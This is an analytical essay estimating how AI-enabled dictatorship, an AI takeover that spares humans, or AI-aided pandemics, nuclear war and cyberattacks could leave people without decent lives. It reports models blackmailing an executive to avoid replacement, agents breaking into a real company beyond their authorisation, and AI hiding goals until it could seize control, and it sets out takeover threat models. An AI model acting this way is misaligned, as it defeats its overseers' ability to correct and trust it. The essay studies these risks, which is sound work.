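AI could also create new ways for a regime to fall. A single security flaw could let someone turn a hundred thousand identical robots against the regime at once, which would be very hard to do with that many soldiers. The AI could also betray its owner. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power makes it very easy for disloyal AI to take that power for itself, because the plotters have to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it.

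### Surveillance and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI already strengthens autocrats comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether local governments buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020. They also found 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies, out of almost three million government contracts.

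Areas that had more unrest in one quarter bought more of this AI in the next. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Some other change, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at the unrest they could predict from local weather. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home but has no obvious connection with police budgets. This estimate of the effect was nearly twice as large, at just under 0.4 standard deviations. Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Agencies that had bought more AI later hired fewer police, and a larger share of their hires were for skilled desk jobs.

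They used the weather again to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it in areas where the police had already bought more AI. Purchases by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no such difference, which suggests that police use of AI was responsible. The police purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and was about three times as likely to start exporting.

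The study supports the idea that AI makes revolt harder, but it covers local unrest, and Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. People in China still protest. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras, and the government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor, which draws partly on social media reports, recorded growing numbers of protests in 2024 and 2025, many by unpaid workers and people whose new homes had never been finished.

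Surveillance of crowds also does little to stop insiders, the people who most often bring dictators down. Caplan argues that better surveillance would not make totalitarian rule last much longer, because the main danger to it comes from secret doubters inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep doubters out. A ruler who could replace the party's officials with AI wouldn't need to know what they were thinking. The fall in police hiring in China is a very small step in that direction, since the police there are still human.

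### Losing freedom without losing a decent life

About 72% of the world's people live in autocracies, according to the 2025 report of V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy. Most of them don't describe their lives as miserable. In the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, people rated their lives on average at about 6.8 in the United Arab Emirates, 6.6 in Saudi Arabia, 6.4 in Vietnam and 5.9 in China. The average was 6.7 in the United States and 4.4 in India, which holds competitive elections.

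People in a police state may give cautious answers, and migrant workers in the Gulf are hard to survey. But fear probably doesn't explain scores this high, because the ladder question is about a person's own life and doesn't mention the government. Most people in these countries can choose whom they marry or where they work, within limits that vary widely, especially for women. By the modest test used here, many have some say over how they live, although almost none over who governs them.

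Life in North Korea is far worse. Gallup doesn't survey the country, so we can't compare life evaluations. UN agencies estimated that more than 40% of its people were undernourished in the early 2020s, and income per head is about one-thirtieth of South Korea's. A UN inquiry in 2014 estimated that the state held 80,000 to 120,000 political prisoners in camps. Most North Koreans probably fail the material test, and nearly all fail the test of having a say, since they can't leave the country and risk being sent to the camps if they complain.

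Afghanistan's average of 1.45 is the lowest of the 147 countries in the 2026 ranking, but the Taliban are only partly responsible. The average was already about 2.5 shortly before they returned to power in 2021. The country had an elected government then, but it was poor and at war. After the Taliban took over, foreign aid stopped and the economy shrank by about a fifth in a year. They have also barred girls from secondary school and women from most jobs, which makes the country poorer.

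### Why rulers might make people miserable when plenty is cheap

Past dictators often kept people poor because they had to choose whom to pay. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) argues that a ruler who depends on a few generals and officials does best by giving them money and favours, while one who depends on millions of voters does better by building schools and roads. North Korea's rulers also spend perhaps a quarter of national income on the armed forces. A ruler who depended on machines would have nobody to pay off, and a very rich economy could keep everyone comfortable for less than 1% of its output. Greed would therefore be a much weaker reason to keep people poor than it has been.

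Rulers with AI might also have less need to keep people afraid. Rulers starve or terrorise people partly to stop them from organising, but well-fed citizens would pose little danger to a ruler with automated police. Caplan accepts that new technology could make totalitarian rule less violent, for example if drugs or genetic engineering made people docile enough to obey without brutality. Their lives would still fail the tests of a decent life, because they would have no real say over how they lived.

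Ideology is more dangerous because abundance doesn't weaken it. Caplan argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to force people to change, including people who couldn't change because they were persecuted for who their parents were. Similarly, the Taliban's ban on girls' education has lost the government money and foreign recognition and does little to protect it from revolt. A ruler with unlimited machines could enforce beliefs like these on everyone for as long as he held them, and perhaps after his death.

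Mistakes could also do great harm. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to transform farming and industry, caused a famine that killed about 30 million people. Caplan notes that people under such governments fear reporting bad news because warning of disaster sounds like disloyalty. Honest AI advisers could warn a dictator that the harvest was failing, but a dictator who punished honest officials might also prefer AI that told him what he wanted to hear.

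The worst possibility is a ruler who wants people to suffer. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that people with strong narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative and sadistic traits are more likely than others to seek power and are often good at getting it, particularly in times of chaos. Hitler, Stalin and Mao, they argue, all seem to have had such traits. Advanced AI could let such a person rule more people for longer. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat, and using them before people gain great power.

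Diagnosing dead dictators from biographies is unreliable, and we know much less about rulers with similar personalities who did little damage. Someone who wants power also may not want to hurt billions of strangers. A narcissist might prefer a prosperous population that adores him. But AI would remove a limit on the few rulers who do enjoy cruelty, because they would no longer need to find and trust thousands of willing guards and torturers.

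### Rival states, company checks and the law

Other countries are probably the strongest protection. Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. If the number of countries doesn't fall, his estimate drops to 0.1%, and if it falls to one, it rises to 25%. He doubts that AI would let one country subdue the rest, because others would copy the breakthrough too quickly. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not conquer the world. A lead in AI might be a bigger advantage than that if the leader could use its AI to pull further ahead, but a group would have to be very confident of victory to attack a nuclear-armed rival.

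Rivalry between states makes it harder for one group to rule the world, but it does less to protect people from their own rulers. If AI kept small groups in power in several large countries, most of humanity could live under such rule without anyone conquering the world. Free countries could still offer refuge and an example of something better, but the example would be less useful if officials who lost faith in their regime had no power to change anything.

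AI companies can make coups harder. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies write rules against helping anyone seize power, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and give several outside groups access to their strongest models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic itself asks. Anthropic reasons that such seizures have needed the cooperation of many people in the past, and that an AI system should be able to refuse as a soldier or an official can.

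Audits can work if the auditors have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only chat with the model and couldn't examine its weights or training data. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the people who had hidden it weren't trying to obstruct them. A chief executive who planned a coup could restrict the auditors' access or switch off the rules on a private copy of the model.

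Laws could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and could stop any one official from changing whom it obeys. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI couldn't give anyone control of all of them. These laws would have to be in place before AI replaced the people who might enforce them. They would do little to protect people in countries where courts already obey the ruler.

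Some measures against other dangers could make this one worse. If governments moved all advanced AI development into a single secure project, fewer reckless companies could cause an accident, but whoever ran the project would have the exclusive access a coup requires. Caplan makes a similar point about world government, which people might accept out of fear, as protection against some other catastrophe.

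### How likely it is

Caplan's 5% is his estimate of the chance of a single world government that lasts a thousand years. Spread evenly over ten centuries, it would come to about 0.5% for the next one. But the broad reading requires only that rulers protected by AI control most of humanity in 2126, whether in one state or several. Caplan also wrote before AI systems could do much office work, let alone a soldier's job.

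There seems to be about a 20% chance that small groups will use AI to hold power in several countries at once. Many large countries are already autocracies whose governments have strong reasons to protect themselves with AI, and coups or elected leaders who refuse to leave could add others. The chance is no higher because the main ways past dictatorships ended would all have to become rare in those countries, and because democracies have decades to prepare. If it happens, there is perhaps a 30% chance that most people will lack decent lives. That estimate is well under half because most autocracies today don't make their people miserable, and because keeping people comfortable would cost so little. It is higher than the one-in-six chance for neglect because people who seize power may be crueller or more fanatical than ordinary officials, and nobody could remove them. Multiplying the two gives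 about 6% on the broad reading, near the bottom of the substantial band (5–20%).

On the strict reading, the chance is remote (under 1%), because the rulers and their families and friends would live well. The exception would be a ruler who left machines to enforce a harsh creed on everyone, including his heirs, and died without giving anyone the power to change it. That would require a single regime that controlled the whole world, machines that kept following his orders after his death, and a founder who cared more about the creed than about his descendants.

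## AI systems take control and leave people alive

AI systems could also gain decisive control against the wishes of the humans in charge, which is called an AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance that it would kill everyone. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative, but if he is even roughly right, a takeover would probably leave survivors.

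In every pathway so far, some people still live well, such as landowners, officials or a dictator's family. A takeover might leave no such group, because AI systems that had no use for human allies could treat billionaires as badly as street vendors. This pathway can therefore satisfy the strict reading as well as the broad one.

### Why AI systems might seek control

Developers train an AI system by rewarding some kinds of behaviour rather than writing its goals into it line by line, so it may learn a goal that produces the behaviour they want during training but not afterwards. A system has a goal in this sense if it reliably steers towards some outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Suppose a company trains an AI system to do research and rewards it whenever reviewers approve its results. The system might learn to aim for approval instead of good research. Anyone who could spot a faked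 result, retrain the system or switch it off would then be an obstacle to its goal.

Even a system that didn't hate anyone would have a reason to control those people, because nearly any goal, including this one, is easier to reach with more computers, more money and nobody able to interfere. A system that could work this out would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take control, so it might pass every safety test.

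Some experimental evidence supports part of this argument. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 leading models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many models tried to blackmail him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and blackmailing one man is far simpler than taking over a country.

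People also find power useful, yet most never try to seize it, because they have scruples, habits and modest ambitions. AI systems trained on human writing might pick up some of these traits. A system that cared only about finishing today's task would also gain little from ruling the world. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than some that AI systems with strange motives would turn down chances to take power, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this.

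### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had authorised them to attack a real company. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites. These incidents support one premise of the takeover argument, that capable AI systems can go well beyond what their developers allow. They also show that a leading developer can fail to prevent this.

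They don't show that AI systems aim for lasting control. An agent can break rules to finish a task without trying to make itself impossible to stop. The agents also ran on computers that people owned and could switch off, and OpenAI paused some of its training in response. To take over, AI systems would have to keep running after people noticed and tried to stop them. They would then have to hold power stations, chip factories and weapons for years, and nobody has reported anything close to that.

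The lack of a serious attempt so far is only mildly reassuring, since a system able to plan a takeover might wait until it could succeed. But less capable systems would probably make clumsy attempts first, which would give people a chance to respond. None of the incidents is evidence of how AI systems would treat people they had defeated.

### Why a takeover might kill most people

AI systems might kill people to win. In a comment on Nate Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks this is most plausible for weaker systems, which couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. They might also threaten people to make them back down, then carry out the threats. He is even more worried that rival AI systems would fight each other and seize resources that people need to live. He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people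 at about 50%.

Greenblatt finds it somewhat reassuring that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. But coup leaders generally want a population to govern and other countries to trade with, and AI systems with enough robots might not need either.

Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason AI systems might kill people even after the fighting had ended. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, might build another, and killing them could be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on his post replied that watching them would also take few resources, because several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with that person's own body. If so, people could survive under permanent guard.

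People might also die as a side effect of rapid industrial growth, for example if machines made the Earth too hot to live on. And some AI systems might have goals that involved killing people or changing them beyond recognition. Greenblatt combines these causes as follows:

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that it kills a large share of people |
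| Goals that involve killing or altering people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5% | Kills about 25% of people on average |
| All causes | About 25% | Kills about 50% of people on average |

In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of near-extinction at about 25%. If the 25% covers industrial growth alone, the total chance of extinction rises to roughly a third.

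### How cheaply AI systems could spare people

Greenblatt's figures are lower than many people's because sparing humanity would take so little time and so few resources. AI systems trying to expand into space could first build shelters and move people into them. He thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, any delay would put more distant galaxies out of reach, but the loss would probably be well under a billionth of everything the AI systems could eventually use.

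Looking after the survivors would take even fewer resources. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, roughly one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. AI systems that had captured most of that output could keep everyone at today's level of energy use with a negligible share of it.

Very slight concern for people could therefore be enough to save them. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and many other things they care about only a little. He thinks the process that forms an AI system's preferences is likely to be messy, so the system could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that built it.

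Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would have at least this slight motivation at about 85%, and the chance that it would be too weak to save people at about 20%:

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

Slight concern for people might not be enough to save them. AI systems might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed too long, or rivals racing each other might be unable to agree on a pause. AI systems might also never get around to protecting people, since people and organisations often neglect tiny priorities, even when they take little effort. But some AI systems might care a great deal about people, or have no interest in growing quickly. After allowing for all of this, Greenblatt estimates about a 75% chance that most people would survive industrial growth.

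His 85% also depends on trade. AI systems might one day meet aliens who cared about humans and would give something in return for finding them alive. They might also be unsure whether they had really won, because somebody could be running a simulation to see how they treated people they had defeated. Some philosophers think that agents can trade without contact, if each does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same. In his later comment, Greenblatt gave only a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough on their own to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide the motive, as long as the AI systems took trade without contact seriously and nobody offered more for something else.

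That 75% seems too high. Nobody has ever observed an alien or a trade without contact, and Soares says one version of the theory looks like "mumbojumbo" to him. Somebody who wanted to trade for humans might also be satisfied with a few frozen specimens.

### Where the two sides disagree

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors. Soares gave a similar warning on the podcast Clearer Thinking about superhuman AI built soon and with anything like today's methods. He does not claim to be certain, and in the discussion below his 2023 post he allows that humanity might get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer.

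On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." They accept that AI systems could end up with slightly human-like preferences, but they think most such preferences would do nothing for actual humans. Someone who likes having a cat around may be just as happy with a toy cat that never needs feeding. Similarly, an AI system that liked something about people might build a replacement it liked better and use the people as raw material.

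Another objection is that someone can care slightly about something and still devote no resources to it. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives the example of a person who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. This person would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might contain a galaxy, and an AI system might always have a better use for a galaxy than keeping people alive.

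Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a small share of what it has, however rich it becomes. He says that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy.

Both sides agree that a powerful AI system with no concern for people, and no outside reason to spare them, would kill everyone. Soares has also accepted that devoting a trillionth of its resources to people in exactly the right way could give them an enjoyable future. They disagree about how likely AI systems are to develop that slight concern for existing people and what they want if nobody has managed to instill it. Christiano thinks the chance is about 50%. Soares thinks that getting an AI system to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it fully safe.

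Christiano's argument is strong enough that no one should be nearly certain everyone would die. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can examine, and they do care a little about weaker creatures. AI systems also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers train them to treat people well. But one species is very little evidence, and a system that treats people well while it is rewarded for doing so might stop once nobody can reward it. If AI systems took control, a chance of about 55% that people would still be alive in 2126 seems reasonable, which is lower than Greenblatt's figures imply and much higher than Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.

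### Why survivors might not have decent lives

The ways of sparing people that take the fewest resources are also the ones people would like least. Greenblatt estimates that scanning people's brains and keeping the scans as software might take only a trillionth of all resources. Shelters would take more, and leaving the Earth intact would take more still, perhaps delaying the AI systems by as much as three years. A stored brain scan isn't a living human being, so a world with only stored scans would meet neither reading. But a shelter could keep people alive for generations in conditions no better than a prison's. AI systems with barely enough concern to save anyone might provide nothing better.

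Whether survivors had decent lives would depend on why AI systems had spared them:

| How survivors live | What would lead to it | Would most have decent lives? | Would it last until 2126? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a well-supplied reserve | Concern for what people want | Yes | Probably |
| In a zoo or bare shelter | Concern only for the species, or a buyer who wants specimens | No | Probably |
| Altered so that they always approve | A goal that training distorted | No | Probably |
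| On leftover land | Indifference, with no urgent use for the land | Some would | Only until AI systems want the land |
| As forced labour | A takeover before robots are good enough | No | Probably not |
| As hostages | A rival that cares about people | Probably not | Only while the rivalry lasts |
| In deliberate suffering | Threats, or a hostile goal | No | Possibly |

A reserve could be very pleasant. Greenblatt thinks the AI systems would lose almost nothing by giving humanity an entire star after a few decades, compared with what they would lose from the initial delay. People there might choose their own work, partners and homes, although guards would stop them from building another AI. Like medieval peasants, they would have no influence over anything outside, but they could still pass all three tests of a decent life.

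AI systems could care about humanity's survival without caring about what people want. Conservationists work hard to save gorillas as a species but do much less for any particular gorilla. To preserve *Homo sapiens*, AI systems might keep ten thousand people in enclosures, choose their partners and treat their illnesses. Those people would be safe and well fed but have no real say over how they lived.

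People might also live with a twisted version of what developers had asked for. For example, an AI system trained to earn high ratings might keep people alive to rate it, and drug them so that they always gave it a 10. They would probably rate their own lives a 10 too. Greenblatt counts anyone changed this drastically without consent as dead, so his death toll includes some people who would still be alive in 2126 but would lack decent lives.

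AI systems that were merely indifferent to people might leave them on land the systems didn't need yet. Communities with good soil and clean water could live well there, but not securely. In 1868, the US government promised the Black Hills to the Lakota and other Sioux peoples. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and the government took the land three years later. People living on land that AI systems had left them would have even less power to defend it than the Sioux had.

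AI systems could also keep people alive because people are useful to them. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock jokes that even a middling AI would think to convince people it was serving them while they built its data centres and mined its minerals. He points out that people already do this work. Most of them are paid and can quit, so being useful to AI doesn't have to mean slavery, but it doesn't guarantee good treatment either. People keep more than 20 billion chickens because chickens are useful, and most of them live in miserable conditions.

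Forced labour would probably not last until 2126. If AI systems took control in 2040, robots might replace nearly all human workers within a few decades, and after that AI systems would need another reason to keep people. Hostages would be valuable only while some rival, such as another AI system or a surviving government with nuclear weapons, cared what happened to them.

Deliberate cruelty is the worst possibility and probably among the least likely. Most goals would give an AI system no reason to make anyone suffer. It might do so to threaten someone who cared about people, and Greenblatt warns that this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. An AI system might also have learned a goal hostile to humans in training, but he thinks such goals are unlikely.

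Any of these arrangements would also have to let people have children. If AI systems took control in 2035, spared everyone alive and prevented further births, the youngest person in 2126 would be about 91. AI systems would normally let people have families if they were concerned with what people want, but might not if their only concern was to avoid killing anyone.

### How likely it is

AI systems seem to have about a 15% chance of taking control by 2126. They have already exceeded their authority, developers don't know how to give them reliable goals, and a century gives them many opportunities to try. The chance is no higher because the systems would have to pursue lasting control, hide that goal from people and other AI systems, and overcome any resistance. Developers might also learn to prevent a takeover after smaller failures.

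If a takeover has a 55% chance of leaving survivors, the chance of a takeover that leaves people alive in 2126 is about 8%, close to one forecaster's 10% for takeover without extinction. In that case, there is perhaps a 40% chance that most survivors would lack decent lives. This is higher than the 30% for dictatorship because AI systems might understand what people value and still have no interest in providing it. It is below half because concern for people is one of the most likely reasons anyone would survive, and AI systems with that concern could provide good lives using almost no extra resources. Recovery would be unlikely, since AI systems with all the power could stop any attempt to change the arrangement. The resulting estimate is about 3% on the broad reading, in the low band (1–5%).

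The strict reading is also in the low band, at 1 to 2%. In perhaps half of the bad outcomes, AI systems would treat everyone the same way, for example by keeping them in shelters or enclosures. In the rest, some people would escape this treatment. People in a remote valley might go on farming undisturbed, or AI systems might keep their promises to a few people who had helped them.

People who are more pessimistic about AI won't always think this outcome is more likely. Someone who sees a 90% chance of takeover, but only a 5% chance that it would leave survivors, would get about 2% on the broad reading, because they expect a takeover to kill nearly everyone. The estimate is highest for someone who thinks that takeover is likely and that AI systems would care slightly about people. A 50% chance of takeover and a 70% chance of survivors would give an estimate of 14%.

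## A pandemic, war or infrastructure failure from which people do not recover

A disaster could also ruin people's lives without leaving anyone, human or machine, in control of the survivors. Someone might use AI to make a pathogen, a nuclear crisis might escalate faster than leaders could follow, or an attack might cut off a continent's electricity for months. But this pathway would leave no decent human lives in 2126 only if the survivors also failed to rebuild.

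RAND, an American research organisation, examined an extreme version of this danger in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet, but not whether it would try.

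The RAND team found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction. Even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads exploded, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold. The team couldn't rule out extinction by pathogens, but a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI system would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberately heating the planet looked like an extinction threat, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's admission that it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

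To cause human extinction in any of these scenarios, an AI system would have to aim for it, control the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintenance. The last would be especially hard, because the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

Vermeer and his colleagues set aside anything less than extinction, writing that "A simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough for us." But a collapse, meaning the loss of most of the world's population or industrial capacity, could end most decent lives without requiring all four capabilities. A terrorist could supply the motive, nobody would have to hunt down remote villages, and the AI could stop working as soon as the damage was done. RAND's doubts about extinction are therefore little reassurance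 about collapse. But its reasons for expecting survivors are also reasons to expect that some of them would eventually live well again.

### How much AI helps someone make a pathogen

Biological attacks are rare because few people want to commit one, and those who do seldom have the skills. David Manheim, who founded a research group on large-scale risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people are too busy for terrorism. AI might give the few who do want to attack the skills they lack. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026).

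Answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that represent parts of the process of making a virus, using a harmless virus.

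Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most tasks and usually got further through the steps. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but AI may have helped a little or even made success less likely.

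The trial was also too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because models, and people's skill at using them, will improve. But they also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find or build.

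Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI often gave wrong advice, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports. This may partly explain why AI helped so little, and better models could correct it. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Better chatbots might not help much with those techniques.

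AI already helps much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners. Newer models have had less demanding tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither the company's model nor a rival's materially helps novices, but the trial was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody did laboratory work.

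In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that before 2030, but o3 had already done it by April 2025. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, they put it at 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their safeguards and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

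The laboratory trial made forecasters slightly less worried. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters and experts, whose median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. After they learned the actual result, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

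If the yearly risk stayed at 0.2%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century would be about 18%; at 1.5%, about 78%. But an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would not end decent life. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, 150 times as many, yet people's average rating of their own lives barely changed worldwide.

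To ruin most lives, a pandemic would have to be far deadlier than Covid, and it would probably have to kill or frighten away so many workers that food deliveries, water treatment and electricity failed too. A small group might one day be able to cause this with advanced AI, but Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself. Defences are improving. The United States has tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on new vaccines and on preventing misuse.

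### Crisis decisions and nuclear famine

AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling any weapons. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so leaders may have only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. If AI systems analysed warnings and proposed responses within seconds, officials might feel they had to act just as fast, and an officer like Petrov might have no time to question a false alarm. Good AI could also recognise false alarms that people would miss, so the effect depends on how militaries use it.

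AI might also weaken deterrence, which works only if each side believes it could retaliate after an attack. Submarines help make retaliation possible because they are hard to find. If a government feared that a rival's AI could locate its submarines or disable its communications, it might launch its missiles before it lost them. This could happen even if the AI didn't work, as long as the government believed it did. A government might also attack because it expected a rival's lead in AI to become permanent.

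These dangers may be remote. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by RAND researchers, describes several routes from AI to war and concludes that such a war is unlikely. Governments also know about some of the risks. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, although nobody can enforce the agreement.

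A large nuclear war could ruin far more lives through hunger than through the explosions. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), Xia and colleagues modelled wars in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years. They calculated how far temperatures would fall, how much less food farms and fisheries would produce, and how many people the remaining food could keep alive.

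In the smallest war modelled, India and Pakistan use 100 relatively small nuclear weapons, sending 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. About 255 million people would lack food by the end of the second year. A larger war between the same countries could starve more than 2 billion people. A war between Russia and the United States, with 150 million tonnes of soot, could starve more than 5 billion.

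The amount of soot is the most disputed part of the calculation. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that, after a small regional war, most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, emphasises how little anyone knows about how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

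The number of deaths also depends on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine in abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios* (Rivers et al., 2024) argues that people could prevent much of the starvation by eating crops they now feed to animals, planting hardier crops and growing seaweed. This would require governments to cooperate just after a nuclear war, so billions of deaths remain possible.

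Even the worst famine in these models wouldn't by itself last until 2126 unless the war came late. Most of the soot would leave the atmosphere within about a decade, and harvests could then recover. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, Australia can still feed its population throughout. Its people would lose imported fuel, medicines and machinery, but many might still have decent lives.

### From a simulated break-in to months without power

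The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI systems can break into computer networks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed 73% of a set of expert-level security puzzles that no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

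A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also took over a simulated industrial control system that no model had taken over before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Industrial control systems operate the equipment in power stations and factories.

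Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* points out that the company network was an easier target than most real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI is now building tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* say that OpenAI released a model with similar scores and no cyber catastrophe followed. But the break-in at Hugging Face that July showed that AI agents can also get into a real company.

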